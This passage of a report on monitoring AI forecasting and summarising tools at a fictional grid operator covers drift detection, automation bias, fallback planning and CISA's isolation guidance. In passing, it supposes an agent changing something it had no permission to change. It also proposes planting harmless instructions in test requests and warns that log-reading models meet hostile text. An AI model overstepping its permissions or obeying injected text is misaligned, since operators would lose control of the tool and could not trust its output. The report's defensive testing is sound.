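Monitoring network traffic detects different problems. Hoque and colleagues used 7,107 two-minute samples of real control-system traffic, 637 of them recorded during attacks. Their detector used only metadata, such as each message's type, timing and sender, and not the message contents. It caught 98 percent of the samples in which an attacker had blocked reports and 87 percent of those with replayed messages, but only 11 percent of those with altered values. The altered values were in the message contents, so a better model using the same metadata would not have found them.

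### Inputs with no physics to check

Regional Power can't run a residual test on its temperature feed, but it can compare the feed with its own thermometers. If the two usually differ by half a degree across the territory, a 2-degree gap is four times the normal difference. The company should also check the age of each reading and look for values that have stopped changing. A thermometer that reports exactly 3.2 degrees for six hours has probably stopped working, even though 3.2 degrees is a plausible temperature.

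Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, built a more elaborate check for electricity-demand forecasts. Six small models examine different features of the input data and the resulting forecast, and a seventh combines their results to accept or reject the data. The researchers designed the check to tolerate harmless changes, such as higher demand in a heatwave, and tested it on three energy datasets with two methods of attack. In every combination of dataset and attack, it scored above 0.91 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are real.

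The system also repairs rejected data, guided by a similar stretch of clean data from the same customer's past. This removed up to 83 percent of the distortion and allowed forecasting to continue. But in a gas shortage, the customer's past data may contain nothing similar. If households turn down their heating and the detector wrongly rejects their readings, the repair could replace true readings with false ones. Planners should therefore be able to see the original readings beside the repaired ones.

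### Comparing advice with a simpler model

Planners should be able to compare the main forecast with one from a backup model that is simple enough for an engineer to check by hand. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) uses a standard model of this kind, Tao's vanilla benchmark, a regression that predicts demand from temperature and the calendar. The paper also points out that a model trained on inflated demand figures will forecast too much demand. Regional Power should therefore train its backup on a separately protected copy of the archive.

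Comparing the two forecasts directly is of limited use because their normal disagreement can hide a fault. Suppose the main forecast has a typical error of 200 MW and the simple one 300 MW. If those errors are independent, the forecasts will typically differ by √(200² + 300²), or about 360 MW, so a 300 MW fault would not stand out.

Regional Power can get a much more sensitive test by running the simple model twice, once with its usual weather feed and once with the national weather service's public forecast. Errors in the simple model affect both runs almost equally, so the difference between them comes from the weather data. If the two sources usually differ by half a degree, the runs will usually differ by about 75 MW. An error of 2 degrees produces a gap of 300 MW, which planners could notice at 06:00, before they schedule any plants.

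For the outage assistant, the simple backup could be the database search suggested earlier, which lists every request affecting the same line. Staff would investigate whenever the search found a conflict that the summary left out.

### Fixed test cases and version records

A demand forecasting model normally produces the same forecast from the same inputs. Regional Power can therefore save the inputs for 50 past days and run them through the model each night. If any forecast changes by more than a rounding error, somebody has changed the model or its settings, whether or not the supplier gave notice.

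The test cases should include rare conditions such as severe cold, public holidays and a missing weather feed. The company should withhold at least some of them from the supplier, so that nobody can tune a new version to pass them.

Language models vary their wording, so staff can check whether each summary mentions the known conflict without requiring identical text. They should run each case several times. If a new version misses a particular conflict one time in five, a single run has a 20 percent chance of revealing the problem, while ten runs have an 89 percent chance. Some test requests should contain a harmless planted instruction to check that the assistant ignores it.

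Each test result belongs in a version record with the date and the model's version, settings, standing instructions and data sources. An engineer who finds that summaries became shorter on 3 March can then see what else changed that day. For a cloud model, the record should show which model answered each request, because a supplier may send some requests to an older model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

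### Adding up small errors

Some faults never produce an alarming error on any one day. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects them by adding up small errors in the same direction:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + e_t − k)

Here e_t is the latest error, measured in units of the typical error, and S_t is the running total, which starts at zero. Subtracting the allowance k each day keeps ordinary errors from accumulating, and the total cannot fall below zero.

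Suppose Regional Power counts an error as positive when demand is higher than forecast. One unit is 200 MW, k is 0.5 and the alarm sounds when the total goes above 4.

| Day | Error in MW | e_t | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 240 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 300 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 220 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 320 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 280 | 1.4 | 4.3 (alarm) |

The sixth error triggers the alarm, although it is smaller than the third and fifth. A common rule that flags any single error above three units (600 MW) would have missed all six. The company would run a second sum with the signs reversed to catch forecasts that are too high.

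Engineers usually set k to half the size of the lasting shift they want to find, so 0.5 suits a shift of 200 MW. SigmaXL's *Tabular CUSUM* notes that an alarm limit of 4 finds small shifts sooner than a limit of 5 but gives more false alarms. Under the usual assumptions, a pair of sums with a limit of 4 gives a false alarm about every 168 days and takes about 8 days to find a 200 MW shift. A limit of 5 raises those figures to about 465 and 10 days. The three-unit rule would take about 44 days to find the same shift.

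One of those assumptions is that errors are independent. Real forecasts often miss in the same direction for several days during a cold spell, which causes more false alarms. The company should therefore test its limit on a few past winters before using it.

A cumulative sum would be too slow for the warm weather feed. It would take about five days to detect a lasting error of 300 MW, but one cold evening is enough to leave the company short of power. It is better suited to detecting slow drift and poisoned training data.

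Monitoring also depends on finding out what happened. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) examines fraud detection, where the truth may arrive long after the decision. Meanwhile, the inputs can look normal while the model's accuracy falls, and poisoned records can enter the next round of training before anyone has checked them. Regional Power learns actual demand within a day, but it could still keep new data out of retraining for a month, and longer if an alarm remains unexplained.

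### Recording what people saw and did

Even when a model's forecast is right, it can mislead a planner if the screen still shows yesterday's copy. The log should therefore record what the model sent, what appeared on the screen and how old the displayed information was. It should also record whether the planner accepted, changed or ignored the advice, and a brief reason. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging inputs and outputs with timestamps, and tracking which devices and users send data out to AI services.

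Overrides can give early warning of a fault. Suppose planners normally override the forecast on one day in ten, but then override it on six days out of 14. Chance alone would produce that many overrides in only about one fortnight in 700. The planners may have noticed a problem that no automatic check covers, so somebody should ask them why they are overriding the forecast.

A very low override rate is harder to interpret. If coordinators accept 99 percent of the assistant's summaries, either the summaries are excellent or nobody is checking them. Regional Power can find out by having someone compare five summaries a day with the original requests. If the assistant leaves something important out of 2 percent of summaries, that person has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one omission in a month.

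For a language model, the log needs to include the full prompt (with any standing instructions), the documents the system retrieved, their versions, and the answer. If a summary leaves out a note about a hospital's backup generator, an investigator needs the retrieved documents to tell whether the model dropped the note or never received it. A simple script can also check that every line name, date and request number in the original appears in the summary. The script would not interpret the meaning of the text, so it would not follow any instructions hidden there.

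These logs should go to storage where neither the supplier nor the tool's own account can edit or delete them. Few people should be able to read them, because prompts may contain confidential grid data.

Software can help people search such records. Shi and colleagues had a language model look for attacks in a public test dataset of logs from several OT devices and cite the entries behind its findings so that a person could confirm them. The model found 78 percent of the periods containing attacks. That is useful to an investigator, but too low to justify closing a case just because the model found nothing. A model that reads logs is also exposed to any hostile text in them.

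### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor detects 95 percent of bad forecasts and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of good ones. If one forecast in 10,000 is bad, a million forecasts will include 100 bad ones, and the monitor will catch 95 of them. It will also give false alarms on 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones. About one in 106 of its 10,094 alarms will be real.

People tend to guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare bad cases are. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that because of this rarity, the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detector's performance. With the numbers above, detecting every bad forecast would raise the share of alarms that are real only from one in 106 to one in 101, while cutting false alarms from 1 percent to 0.01 percent would make nearly half of all alarms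 real.

A second, independent check can have much the same effect. If it is as good as the first, both will raise an alarm on about 90 of the 100 bad forecasts and only about 100 of the good ones, so 47 percent of double alarms are real. This works only if the two checks raise false alarms for different reasons. If both react badly to the same cold spell, they will raise false alarms together.

False alarms also use up attention. The traffic detector that Hoque and colleagues tested gave false alarms on 2.4 percent of normal samples, or about six in an eight-hour shift. They warn that this could cause alarm fatigue in a real control room.

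If attacks become so common in a crisis that one forecast in 100 is bad, nearly half of the original monitor's alarms will be real. But a crisis also makes good data look strange, which can cause more false alarms. If the false-alarm rate rises from 1 to 10 percent at the same time, only about 9 percent of alarms will be real, though that is still about nine times the peacetime figure.

### When to investigate, restrict or switch off

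Acting on an alarm makes sense when the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost. Suppose that relying on a bad forecast costs Regional Power $500,000 on average, which allows for a one-in-ten chance of the $5 million loss described earlier. It has three possible responses, with invented costs:

- Investigating takes an engineer's time, worth $100.
- Restricting the forecast means using it but scheduling extra plants. This costs $15,000 a day and prevents 80 percent of the harm.
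- Switching the forecast off and using a cruder method costs $40,000 a day in extra reserves and prevents all of the harm.

If *p* is the probability that the forecast is bad, the company should investigate when *p* × $500,000 exceeds $100, or when *p* is above 0.02 percent. Restricting is worthwhile when *p* × 0.8 × $500,000 exceeds $15,000, or when *p* is above about 4 percent. Switching off costs $25,000 more than restricting and prevents the remaining 20 percent of the harm, so it is the better choice when *p* is above 25 percent.

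| Evidence | Probability that the forecast is bad | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm yet | 0.01% | Carry on |
| One alarm in normal times | 0.9% | Investigate |
| One alarm in a crisis, with more attacks and more false alarms | 9% | Restrict and investigate |
| Two independent alarms in normal times | 47% | Switch off |

The company can replace these figures with its own. A tool that is easy to replace should have a lower switch-off threshold, so a tested fallback makes it easier to be cautious. These rules also keep staff from disabling a useful forecast at every false alarm, which would soon lead them to ignore the monitor.

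An alarm deserves more concern the longer it goes unexplained. If engineers can explain nine out of ten false alarms within an hour, and never explain away a real one, the probability that an alarm is real rises from 0.9 percent to about 9 percent after an hour without an explanation. Planners should then restrict use of the forecast. On a cold morning they must do so before 11:00, the latest time to start the slow plant. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses a related approach, in which security staff follow waiting-time rules instead of acting on every signal or ignoring them all.

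Some evidence is strong enough to act on alone. Chance is not a credible explanation if the digital fingerprint of the model file no longer matches the version record and nobody has installed an update, or if an agent has changed something it had no permission to change. In such cases, the shift supervisor should have authority to switch the tool off immediately, without the supplier's agreement.

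### Telling a real crisis from an attack

*Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) distinguishes data drift, in which familiar behaviour becomes more or less common, from concept drift, in which the behaviour itself changes. An unusually cold January is data drift for Regional Power's forecast. It would be concept drift if households responded to a gas shortage by heating fewer rooms at the same outdoor temperature. A monitor that checks only the weather feed would miss this change, because the temperatures are ordinary and correct.

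Either kind can trigger the same alarms as an attack. Regional Power can narrow down the cause by combining its checks.

| Pattern | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The simple model gives different answers with the two weather sources, while the fixed test cases give their usual results | Bad weather data |
| The fixed test cases give new results | Changed model or settings |
| The fixed cases and weather sources look normal, but demand keeps missing both forecasts in the same direction | Real change in demand, or false demand readings |

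The fixed cases are especially useful in a crisis because their inputs never change, so a war or gas shortage can't alter what the model predicts for a stored day in 2024. They can't be used to tell whether a real change and an attack are happening together, so a good explanation for one alarm is no reason to stop checking the others.

Staff need evidence from outside the metering system to tell a real change in demand from false readings. They could ask large customers how much power they are using, or compare total demand with the output of power plants and the flow on lines to neighbouring grids.

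Researchers have had some success detecting sudden changes. *Detecting Cyber Attacks in Power System AGC Using a Drifted Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process* (2026) tested a detector for the automatic system that keeps a grid's frequency steady. In simulations of false data alongside 125 combinations of load changes in three areas, the detector found the attack every time, within 2.4 seconds. However, a jump in load is much simpler than weeks of altered behaviour, and automatic control provides a fast stream of measurements, which a daily forecast does not.

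Detectors can also become less accurate over time. Hoque and colleagues tested one on recordings of normal operation and five types of attack. When they shuffled the recordings before dividing them into training and test data, its average F1 score across the six categories was 0.96. When they trained it on earlier data and tested it on later data, the score fell to 0.88. The scores of four other kinds of model fell by similar amounts. Shuffling had put near-identical moments in both sets, which made the test too easy. An operator buying a monitor should ask for results from data recorded after the training period, preferably including a disruption.

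Some detectors fail completely when the grid's layout changes. Operators may reroute power after losing a line, which alters the normal relationship between measurements. In *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) trained a detector on raw measurements from one layout of a 14-node grid. Its F1 score was 0.75 on that layout and zero on the others. A detector that used only J, the residual energy from state estimation, scored above 0.99 on both the original layout and the others, because state estimation had already taken the new layout into account. In a separate trial with correlated meter errors, a version that needed no examples of attacks scored only about 0.64.

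*Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) favours ADWIN, a method that adjusts how much past data a model uses according to how fast the data is changing. This helps when data drifts for legitimate reasons, but an attacker who alters the data slowly enough could cause an adaptive monitor to accept false values, much as the slow attacks defeated the trend test. Regional Power could run an adaptive monitor beside one with a fixed baseline. The fixed one would give more alarms in a crisis, and engineers would reset it only after confirming why conditions had changed.

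### Keeping the monitor separate

A monitor that runs on the same host as the tool will fail when the host does, and then it can't raise an alarm. If Regional Power ran both in the same cloud, an outage could leave planners with an old forecast and no warning that it was old. Sharing data is just as risky, because a monitor that checked the forecast using the same weather feed would detect no discrepancy when both were wrong by 2 degrees.

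Monitoring also depends on how alarms are delivered. During the Microsoft outage of November 2026, even a monitor on an unaffected server would have failed to warn anyone if it sent its alarms by Outlook.

A separate monitor for the demand forecast need not be expensive, because the simple model, the fixed-case comparisons and the cumulative sums can run on an ordinary computer in Regional Power's building. The monitor needs its own login, which the forecast supplier can't use, and a way to alert the control room without the internet, such as a text message through a mobile modem or a light on the wall. It should receive copies of the forecast and the measurements but be unable to change either.

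The monitor cannot be fully independent of the forecast, because both use actual demand data and Regional Power has only one set of customer meters. The company should record that overlap in its dependency map. It should also arrange an alert for when the monitor stops reporting. For example, the monitor can send a short signal every five minutes, and a second device can alert the shift supervisor when two in a row fail to arrive. Staff can test this once a month by unplugging the monitor and waiting for the alert.

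## Noticing failure and operating without the tool

A monitor can text Regional Power's shift supervisor, but somebody still has to believe the warning and stop using the forecast. Some faults will never trigger a monitor, so a planner or coordinator has to notice them. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how well people do this.

### How often people accept wrong advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. This bias can cause errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it.

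In a 1998 flight-simulator study by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, 25 airline pilots missed about 55 percent of the automation failures that no warning pointed out. When a false engine-fire message appeared, nearly all shut the engine down, although the other instruments looked normal. A year later Skitka's team gave students a simpler flight task. Those without an automated aid responded correctly to 97 percent of events, while those with one responded correctly to only 59 percent of the events it failed to flag.

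Experiments with newer AI tools find smaller effects. In 2024 Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 7 percent of cases, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct first estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a pooled analysis in which faulty clinical software made a wrong judgement 26 percent more likely. If doctors working alone made 10 errors per 100 cases, they would make between 12 and 13 with the faulty software.

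People can also trust a tool too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US military cadets and members of the public made an identification, saw an AI system's suggestion and could then change their answer. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. But committing to an answer first probably made participants harder to sway, and the experiment did not measure errors of omission.

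The type of participant matters too. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four without it all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the others used paid online workers with nothing at stake.

Regional Power's planners should therefore do better than the students, because they know the job and learn the next day whether the forecast was right. Its outage coordinators are in a weaker position because they may never find out that a summary left out a conflict, so they get little practice in spotting omissions.

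### Explanations, time pressure and training

Explanations do not reliably make people more careful. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was correct. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people who solved mazes with an AI system's help, and found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made an answer much easier to check. For an outage assistant, a link to the relevant sentence in the original request is therefore probably more useful than a paragraph of reasoning.

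Checking also has to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several such designs on 199 people in 2021, including one that asked people to give their own answer first. The designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them least. Regional Power could ask planners to write down a rough peak before opening the forecast. This would take a minute and give them a figure to compare with the forecast.

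Evidence on time pressure is inconclusive, according to *Stuck on Suggestions*, and the effect may depend on the task. In Rosbach's experiment, a time limit did not make automation bias more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

In 2000, Skitka's team found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. Crews of two made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. A second signature on an outage approval therefore adds little if both people read the same summary, so the second person should read the original request.

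Seeing a tool fail during training may teach operators to check it better than a lecture would. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues ran 24 people through a simulated control-room task with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The experiment was small, but Regional Power could easily apply the idea by including a few summaries with known omissions when it trains new coordinators.

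### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The largest blackout in North American history began with operators who did not know that their software had failed. FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, Ohio. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), based in Indiana, was supposed to watch the wider region and warn its members of danger.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | Inaccurate input data makes MISO's state estimation unusable |
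| About 13:00 | An analyst corrects the data but forgets to turn the automatic runs back on |
| 13:31 | A FirstEnergy generating unit on Lake Erie shuts down |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility phones about a line that briefly disconnected; FirstEnergy's operators have seen no alarm |
| 15:05 to 15:41 | Three high-voltage lines touch trees and disconnect |
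| About 15:45 | FirstEnergy's operators begin to suspect the alarm software |
| 16:04 | MISO's tools are fully back in service |
| 16:06 | Another major line disconnects and the failure spreads out of control |

The blackout of August 14, 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in eight US states and Canada within minutes. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) found that the operators took more than 90 minutes to suspect the alarm software. They received no alarms in that time, when they would normally have received several.

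FirstEnergy's control system kept collecting valid measurements, as BTW Media explains, so an operator who looked through the displays could have found the missing lines. Nobody did so systematically, because the absence of alarms suggested that nothing was wrong. The company's computer staff knew that the servers running the alarm software had failed, and restarted them, but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again.

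Investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by cutting off part of the Cleveland area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. Its operators had no reason to take such a drastic step while they believed the grid was healthy. Besides the software, the investigators blamed overgrown trees, FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system and weak support from the regional coordinators.

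Neither of the failed programs used AI or had been attacked. But an AI alarm assistant could make the same lack of alarms more misleading, because it can describe an empty alarm list in reassuring terms.

Phone calls matter as much as software for noticing that a tool has failed. Several outsiders told FirstEnergy that afternoon that something was wrong, but its operators trusted their screens. A control room could adopt a rule that when two outside reports contradict a tool, operators treat it as failed until somebody has checked it. NERC also noted that FirstEnergy had no specific procedure requiring it to warn MISO when it lost a critical control-room function. Regional Power should require anyone who finds a tool broken, including the computer staff and the supplier, to phone the person relying on it.

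MISO mistakenly left a tool switched off after a repair. A checklist for returning a tool to service would have caught this. For an AI model, the checklist should also include the fixed test cases.

### Fallback in four stages

Staff who stop trusting a tool need a fallback, which can have four stages: restricting the tool, using a simpler model, applying fixed rules and working manually. There is little published evidence on what each stage costs an operator, so the figures below, for Regional Power's demand forecast, are invented.

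| Stage | Data needed | Extra staff | Typical error | Extra cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the forecast | All the usual feeds | None, but an hour of a planner's time | 200 MW if the forecast is sound | $15,000 |
| Simpler model | Tomorrow's temperatures and the calendar | One planner trained to run it | 300 MW | $40,000 |
| Fixed rules | Today's temperatures and a printed table | Two planners, one checking the other | 540 MW | $136,000 |
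| Manual operation | Readings by phone and paper records of similar days | Two posts around the clock, or about ten people | 700 MW | $200,000 |

Larger forecast errors raise costs because they require more reserve. Regional Power normally holds 250 MW in reserve for a typical error of 200 MW, or 1.25 MW for each megawatt of error. At the same ratio, the simpler model's typical error of 300 MW requires 375 MW, 125 MW more than usual. At $320 per megawatt per day, the extra reserve costs $40,000 a day. The cost of restricting the forecast is the figure used earlier for scheduling extra plants.

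The jump in cost comes from losing the weather forecast. The printed table lists expected demand for each temperature and type of day, and is about as accurate as the simpler model. But without a weather forecast, planners have to assume tomorrow will be as cold as today. If winter temperatures typically change by 3 degrees from one day to the next, that adds an error of 450 MW, at 150 MW per degree. Combined with the table's own 300 MW error, this gives a typical error of √(300² + 450²), or about 540 MW. A planner who can get tomorrow's temperature by phone or radio would save the company almost $100,000 a day.

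The right stage depends on what has failed, so staff do not have to go through the stages in order. If the weather feed is corrupted, a simpler model that uses the same feed will be wrong too. If a gas shortage has cut demand by 900 MW, a table based on past winters will be 900 MW too high. Planners would do better to start from yesterday's actual demand, which already reflects the cut, and adjust it for temperature.

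The outage assistant is different because manual work is slower but no less accurate. Coordinators could first restrict the assistant's role by reading the original safety-related requests themselves. Without the assistant, they could fall back on the database search. They can read only 45 of the 60 requests that arrive each day, but they could keep up if a fixed rule postponed the 20 least urgent. After a month they would have postponed 600 requests, and some of the neglected equipment would start to fail.

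Without the tool, transport operators can use fixed rules. Air traffic managers can space aircraft further apart, dispatchers can run trains in timetable order, and ports can assign berths in order of arrival. These rules waste capacity on a normal day, but they are easy to apply and false predictions can't easily corrupt them.

### What CI Fortify asks of operators

In a geopolitical crisis, Regional Power could lose all its outside connections at once or have to cut them itself. On 5 May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, a voluntary initiative to prepare infrastructure operators for this.

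CISA based its guidance on the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025), which asks operators to be able to isolate their vital OT for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild it completely if necessary. CISA asks for "weeks to months". According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA describes isolation and recovery as emergency planning objectives that could reduce the threat within the next few years.

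CISA tells operators to assume that during a conflict, outside connections, including telecommunications, the internet, suppliers and service providers, will be unreliable, and that attackers will already have some access to the OT network. Disconnecting that network is therefore not enough, because an intruder may have left behind a program that can cause damage without an outside connection.

Crowell & Moring set out CISA's four steps for isolation:

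1. Identify critical customers, such as military sites and essential local services, and set a minimum level of service for them.
2. Work out which OT equipment is vital to that service, and what that equipment depends on.
3. Update continuity plans and engineering procedures so that the operator can run safely for weeks to months without suppliers, remote monitoring, cloud tools or the business network.
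4. Follow messages from CISA and the government department responsible for the sector, and set up backup ways to receive them.

To prepare for recovery, operators should document their systems and back up critical files, practise replacing equipment and changing to manual operation, and find anything in the recovery process that needs an outside connection, such as software that must contact a licence server before it will start. For an AI tool, the backup should include the model, its settings and its data archive, and staff should check that all of them work on a computer with no internet connection.

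The first step is harder for some services than for others. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said that a power company can choose to supply one customer rather than another when capacity is short, but that water systems are not designed to do this.

#### The isolation guidance of July 2026

CISA (2026) announced more detailed advice on 28 July, written with the Australian Signals Directorate, the FBI and other partners. The directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) recommends isolating in stages as the threat grows, with the trigger for each stage agreed in advance. It gives an example for a fictional electricity company, and the right-hand column below applies that example to Regional Power.

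| Isolation stage | Likely effect on decision tools |
|---|---|
| Block remote workers from OT | Tools keep running, but engineers at home can't check live readings |
| Block access to OT from the company's own offices | Planners have to phone the control room for readings |
| Cut all links between OT and other networks | The cloud forecast stops receiving new demand data |
| Cut lower-priority links to other operators' OT | State estimation may lose some neighbours' measurements |
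| Isolate vital systems completely | Only tools inside the isolated network receive live data |

In the third stage, the cloud forecast could easily mislead planners because it would still arrive each morning and look normal, but would be based on increasingly old demand data. Staff would have to enter daily totals by hand or stop using the forecast.

The guidance stresses that vital OT should not share active equipment, such as switches and servers, with other networks. It also lists less obvious dependencies, including login services, shared storage and precise time sources. Operators should test the isolation of all their vital systems together, because testing one system alone may miss its dependence on another. They should have a paper copy of the plan and, after disconnecting, keep checking that nobody has accidentally reconnected the networks.

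Isolation also creates risks. Systems miss security updates, outside experts can't see what is happening, and staff have to carry data in on USB drives and similar media, which may be infected. The computers that scan those drives may also be out of date. Regional Power would face this risk if planners brought the weather forecast into the control room on a USB drive every morning. Reading a few temperatures over the phone would be safer.

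Some operators cannot disconnect completely because their sites are far apart or their service needs the internet. The agencies advise them to encrypt the links they keep, strengthen the boundary around their OT and be ready to rebuild it quickly. They may also use data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction.

### How many operators could work by hand

Only 15 percent of respondents to a survey said that their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours, which suggests that few operators are close to CISA's goal. The figure has circulated since November, and The IT Nerd noted that the OT Cyber Coalition's report on AI security repeated it.

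The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, presented its annual survey of industrial security on 10 November (SANS (2026) lists it as the ninth). According to *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026), SANS asked whether critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without their central control system. Of the 696 people surveyed, 15 percent said they were fully capable, 34 percent said partially, and 40 percent did not know.

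The 40 percent may be the more worrying figure. These people would have to do the work and don't know whether they can, which suggests their organisations have probably never tried. Of those who gave an answer, one in four said they were fully capable.

Executives were far more confident in a separate SANS survey, where every security leader who answered expected production to continue if the company's office computers were fully compromised. Thirty-eight percent expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62 percent to manage for a time on manual controls. Hinton (2026) notes in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS did not say how many leaders responded. Losing the office network is also a milder problem than losing the central control system, so the difference in questions may explain some of the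 gap.

Seven security companies sponsored the survey, several of which sell monitoring tools, and the answers are opinions rather than test results. In an earlier SANS survey from 2023, 56 percent of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during an incident (SANS). This is consistent with the 15 percent, because a plan that works for an afternoon can still fail within a week.

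The 15 percent does not measure how many operators could cope without AI advice, because running a plant without its central control system is much harder than scheduling plants without a forecast. But CISA's three-month goal is also far more demanding than the survey question, which covered 48 hours.

#### Why months are harder than days

Suppose Regional Power has 60 people who can operate a substation by hand. Two people working 12-hour shifts with no days off can staff one substation around the clock, so the company could cover 30 substations for a few days. Over several months, it would need the usual five people for each, so it could cover only 12. CISA's first step, choosing critical customers, would determine which substations to staff.

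Depending on a few experts makes this worse. In the SANS survey, 68 percent said losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk. These experts may also work for the company's supplier. Fifty-eight percent said they would be unable to operate within a year if their main automation supplier disappeared tomorrow.

#### Skills that fade

People lose skills they leave to a tool, though not all at the same rate. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument, and grid planners do mostly that kind of work.

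AI may cause a similar loss within months. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after they began using it to find growths. The share of patients in whom they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. The study covered 1,443 patients but was not a randomised trial, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall.

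The best protection is regular practice of manual work on ordinary days, separate from rehearsals for switching to it. Regional Power's coordinators could work without the assistant one day a month, which would delay about 15 requests. Planners could take turns producing the day's forecast from the printed table and comparing it with the model's. The comparison would also show whether the table was still accurate.

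### Cost and lost efficiency

CI Fortify would require many operators to rebuild their networks before they could disconnect safely. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reports research by the security company Forescout, which found that OT devices often share parts of a network with office equipment. Separate switches, cables and servers cost money, as do trained staff who are seldom needed. The Australian guidance acknowledges that operators may struggle at first because of their network design and staffing levels.

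The agencies' main reply is that the same preparations help in storms, accidents and other disruptions, which are much more common than wars. They also argue that operators can make the changes gradually, since each additional separation makes an attack harder. That is a fair answer for an operator that can redirect some of its maintenance budget, but it doesn't help a small utility with no money to redirect.

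CISA has offered to assess some operators' plans and has started with a few pilot cases, but staff cuts have hit the regional offices meant to do much of this work. The government has approved 329 new hires across the agency. Alger reports in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* that CISA is also rolling back services that support infrastructure operators, so a small utility should not count on its help.

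John Strand objects that some old systems cannot be isolated without serious operational problems. The guidance's alternatives for such systems partly address this, but his objection is still a good reason to test carefully. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline shut down the largest US fuel pipeline after criminals broke into its office network, and fuel shortages on the East Coast lasted about a week. The company protected its OT by stopping the service, which isolation is supposed to avoid.

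Keeping people trained for the old method uses some of the staff time that AI tools save, and operators may also object to it for that reason. For Regional Power's forecast, keeping the fallback still looks worthwhile. Suppose it costs $200,000 a year to maintain the simpler model, train planners to use it and arrange to get temperatures by phone. Using the simpler model instead of fixed rules would save $96,000 a day, or about $8.6 million over a 90-day crisis. The expected savings would exceed the cost if the chance of such a crisis were above about 2.3 percent a year. Nobody can estimate that chance well, but even without a crisis, using the simpler model during two days of ordinary outage a year would save $192,000, which is most of the annual cost.

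The case for full manual operation is weaker. Keeping ten extra people trained and available could cost more than $1 million a year, and the company might never need them. Regional Power could instead train recent retirees and staff from other departments, and agree with neighbouring utilities to share staff in an emergency. The neighbours may be short of staff in the same crisis, so the company should count only its own people when it decides how many substations it can run by hand.

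## Stress-testing tools in simulation

Regional Power has a simpler model and a printed table to fall back on, but it does not know how wrong its main forecast can be before customers lose power. It can find out safely with a stress test, a measured trial under severe but plausible conditions, by running a copy of the forecasting tool through a simulated crisis. It makes sense to test the tool alone before involving operators and outside organisations, so that their time isn't spent on faults a computer can find overnight.

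### Building an isolated copy

The copy should have the same model version, settings and data formats as the live tool. It should run on computers that cannot reach the live tool, because otherwise a test forecast could appear on a planner's screen, or invented data could enter the archive and be used to train the next version. CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn against exposing real operating data in test systems, which are often less well protected. If the tool runs in a supplier's cloud, the supplier has to provide the copy. Regional Power can use its fixed test cases to check that the copy and the live tool give the same answers.

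A grid simulator then stands in for the real grid:

1. Replay a past day with its true inputs, and check that the simulator reproduces what happened.
2. Remove or alter an input and run the tool.
3. Turn the advice into action by a fixed rule, such as scheduling 750 MW more than the forecast.
4. Run the simulated grid with the demand that the scenario specifies, whatever the tool predicted.
5. Record the physical result, such as overloaded lines, customers cut off and hours without power.
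6. Repeat the run with the backup model, and again with no tool.

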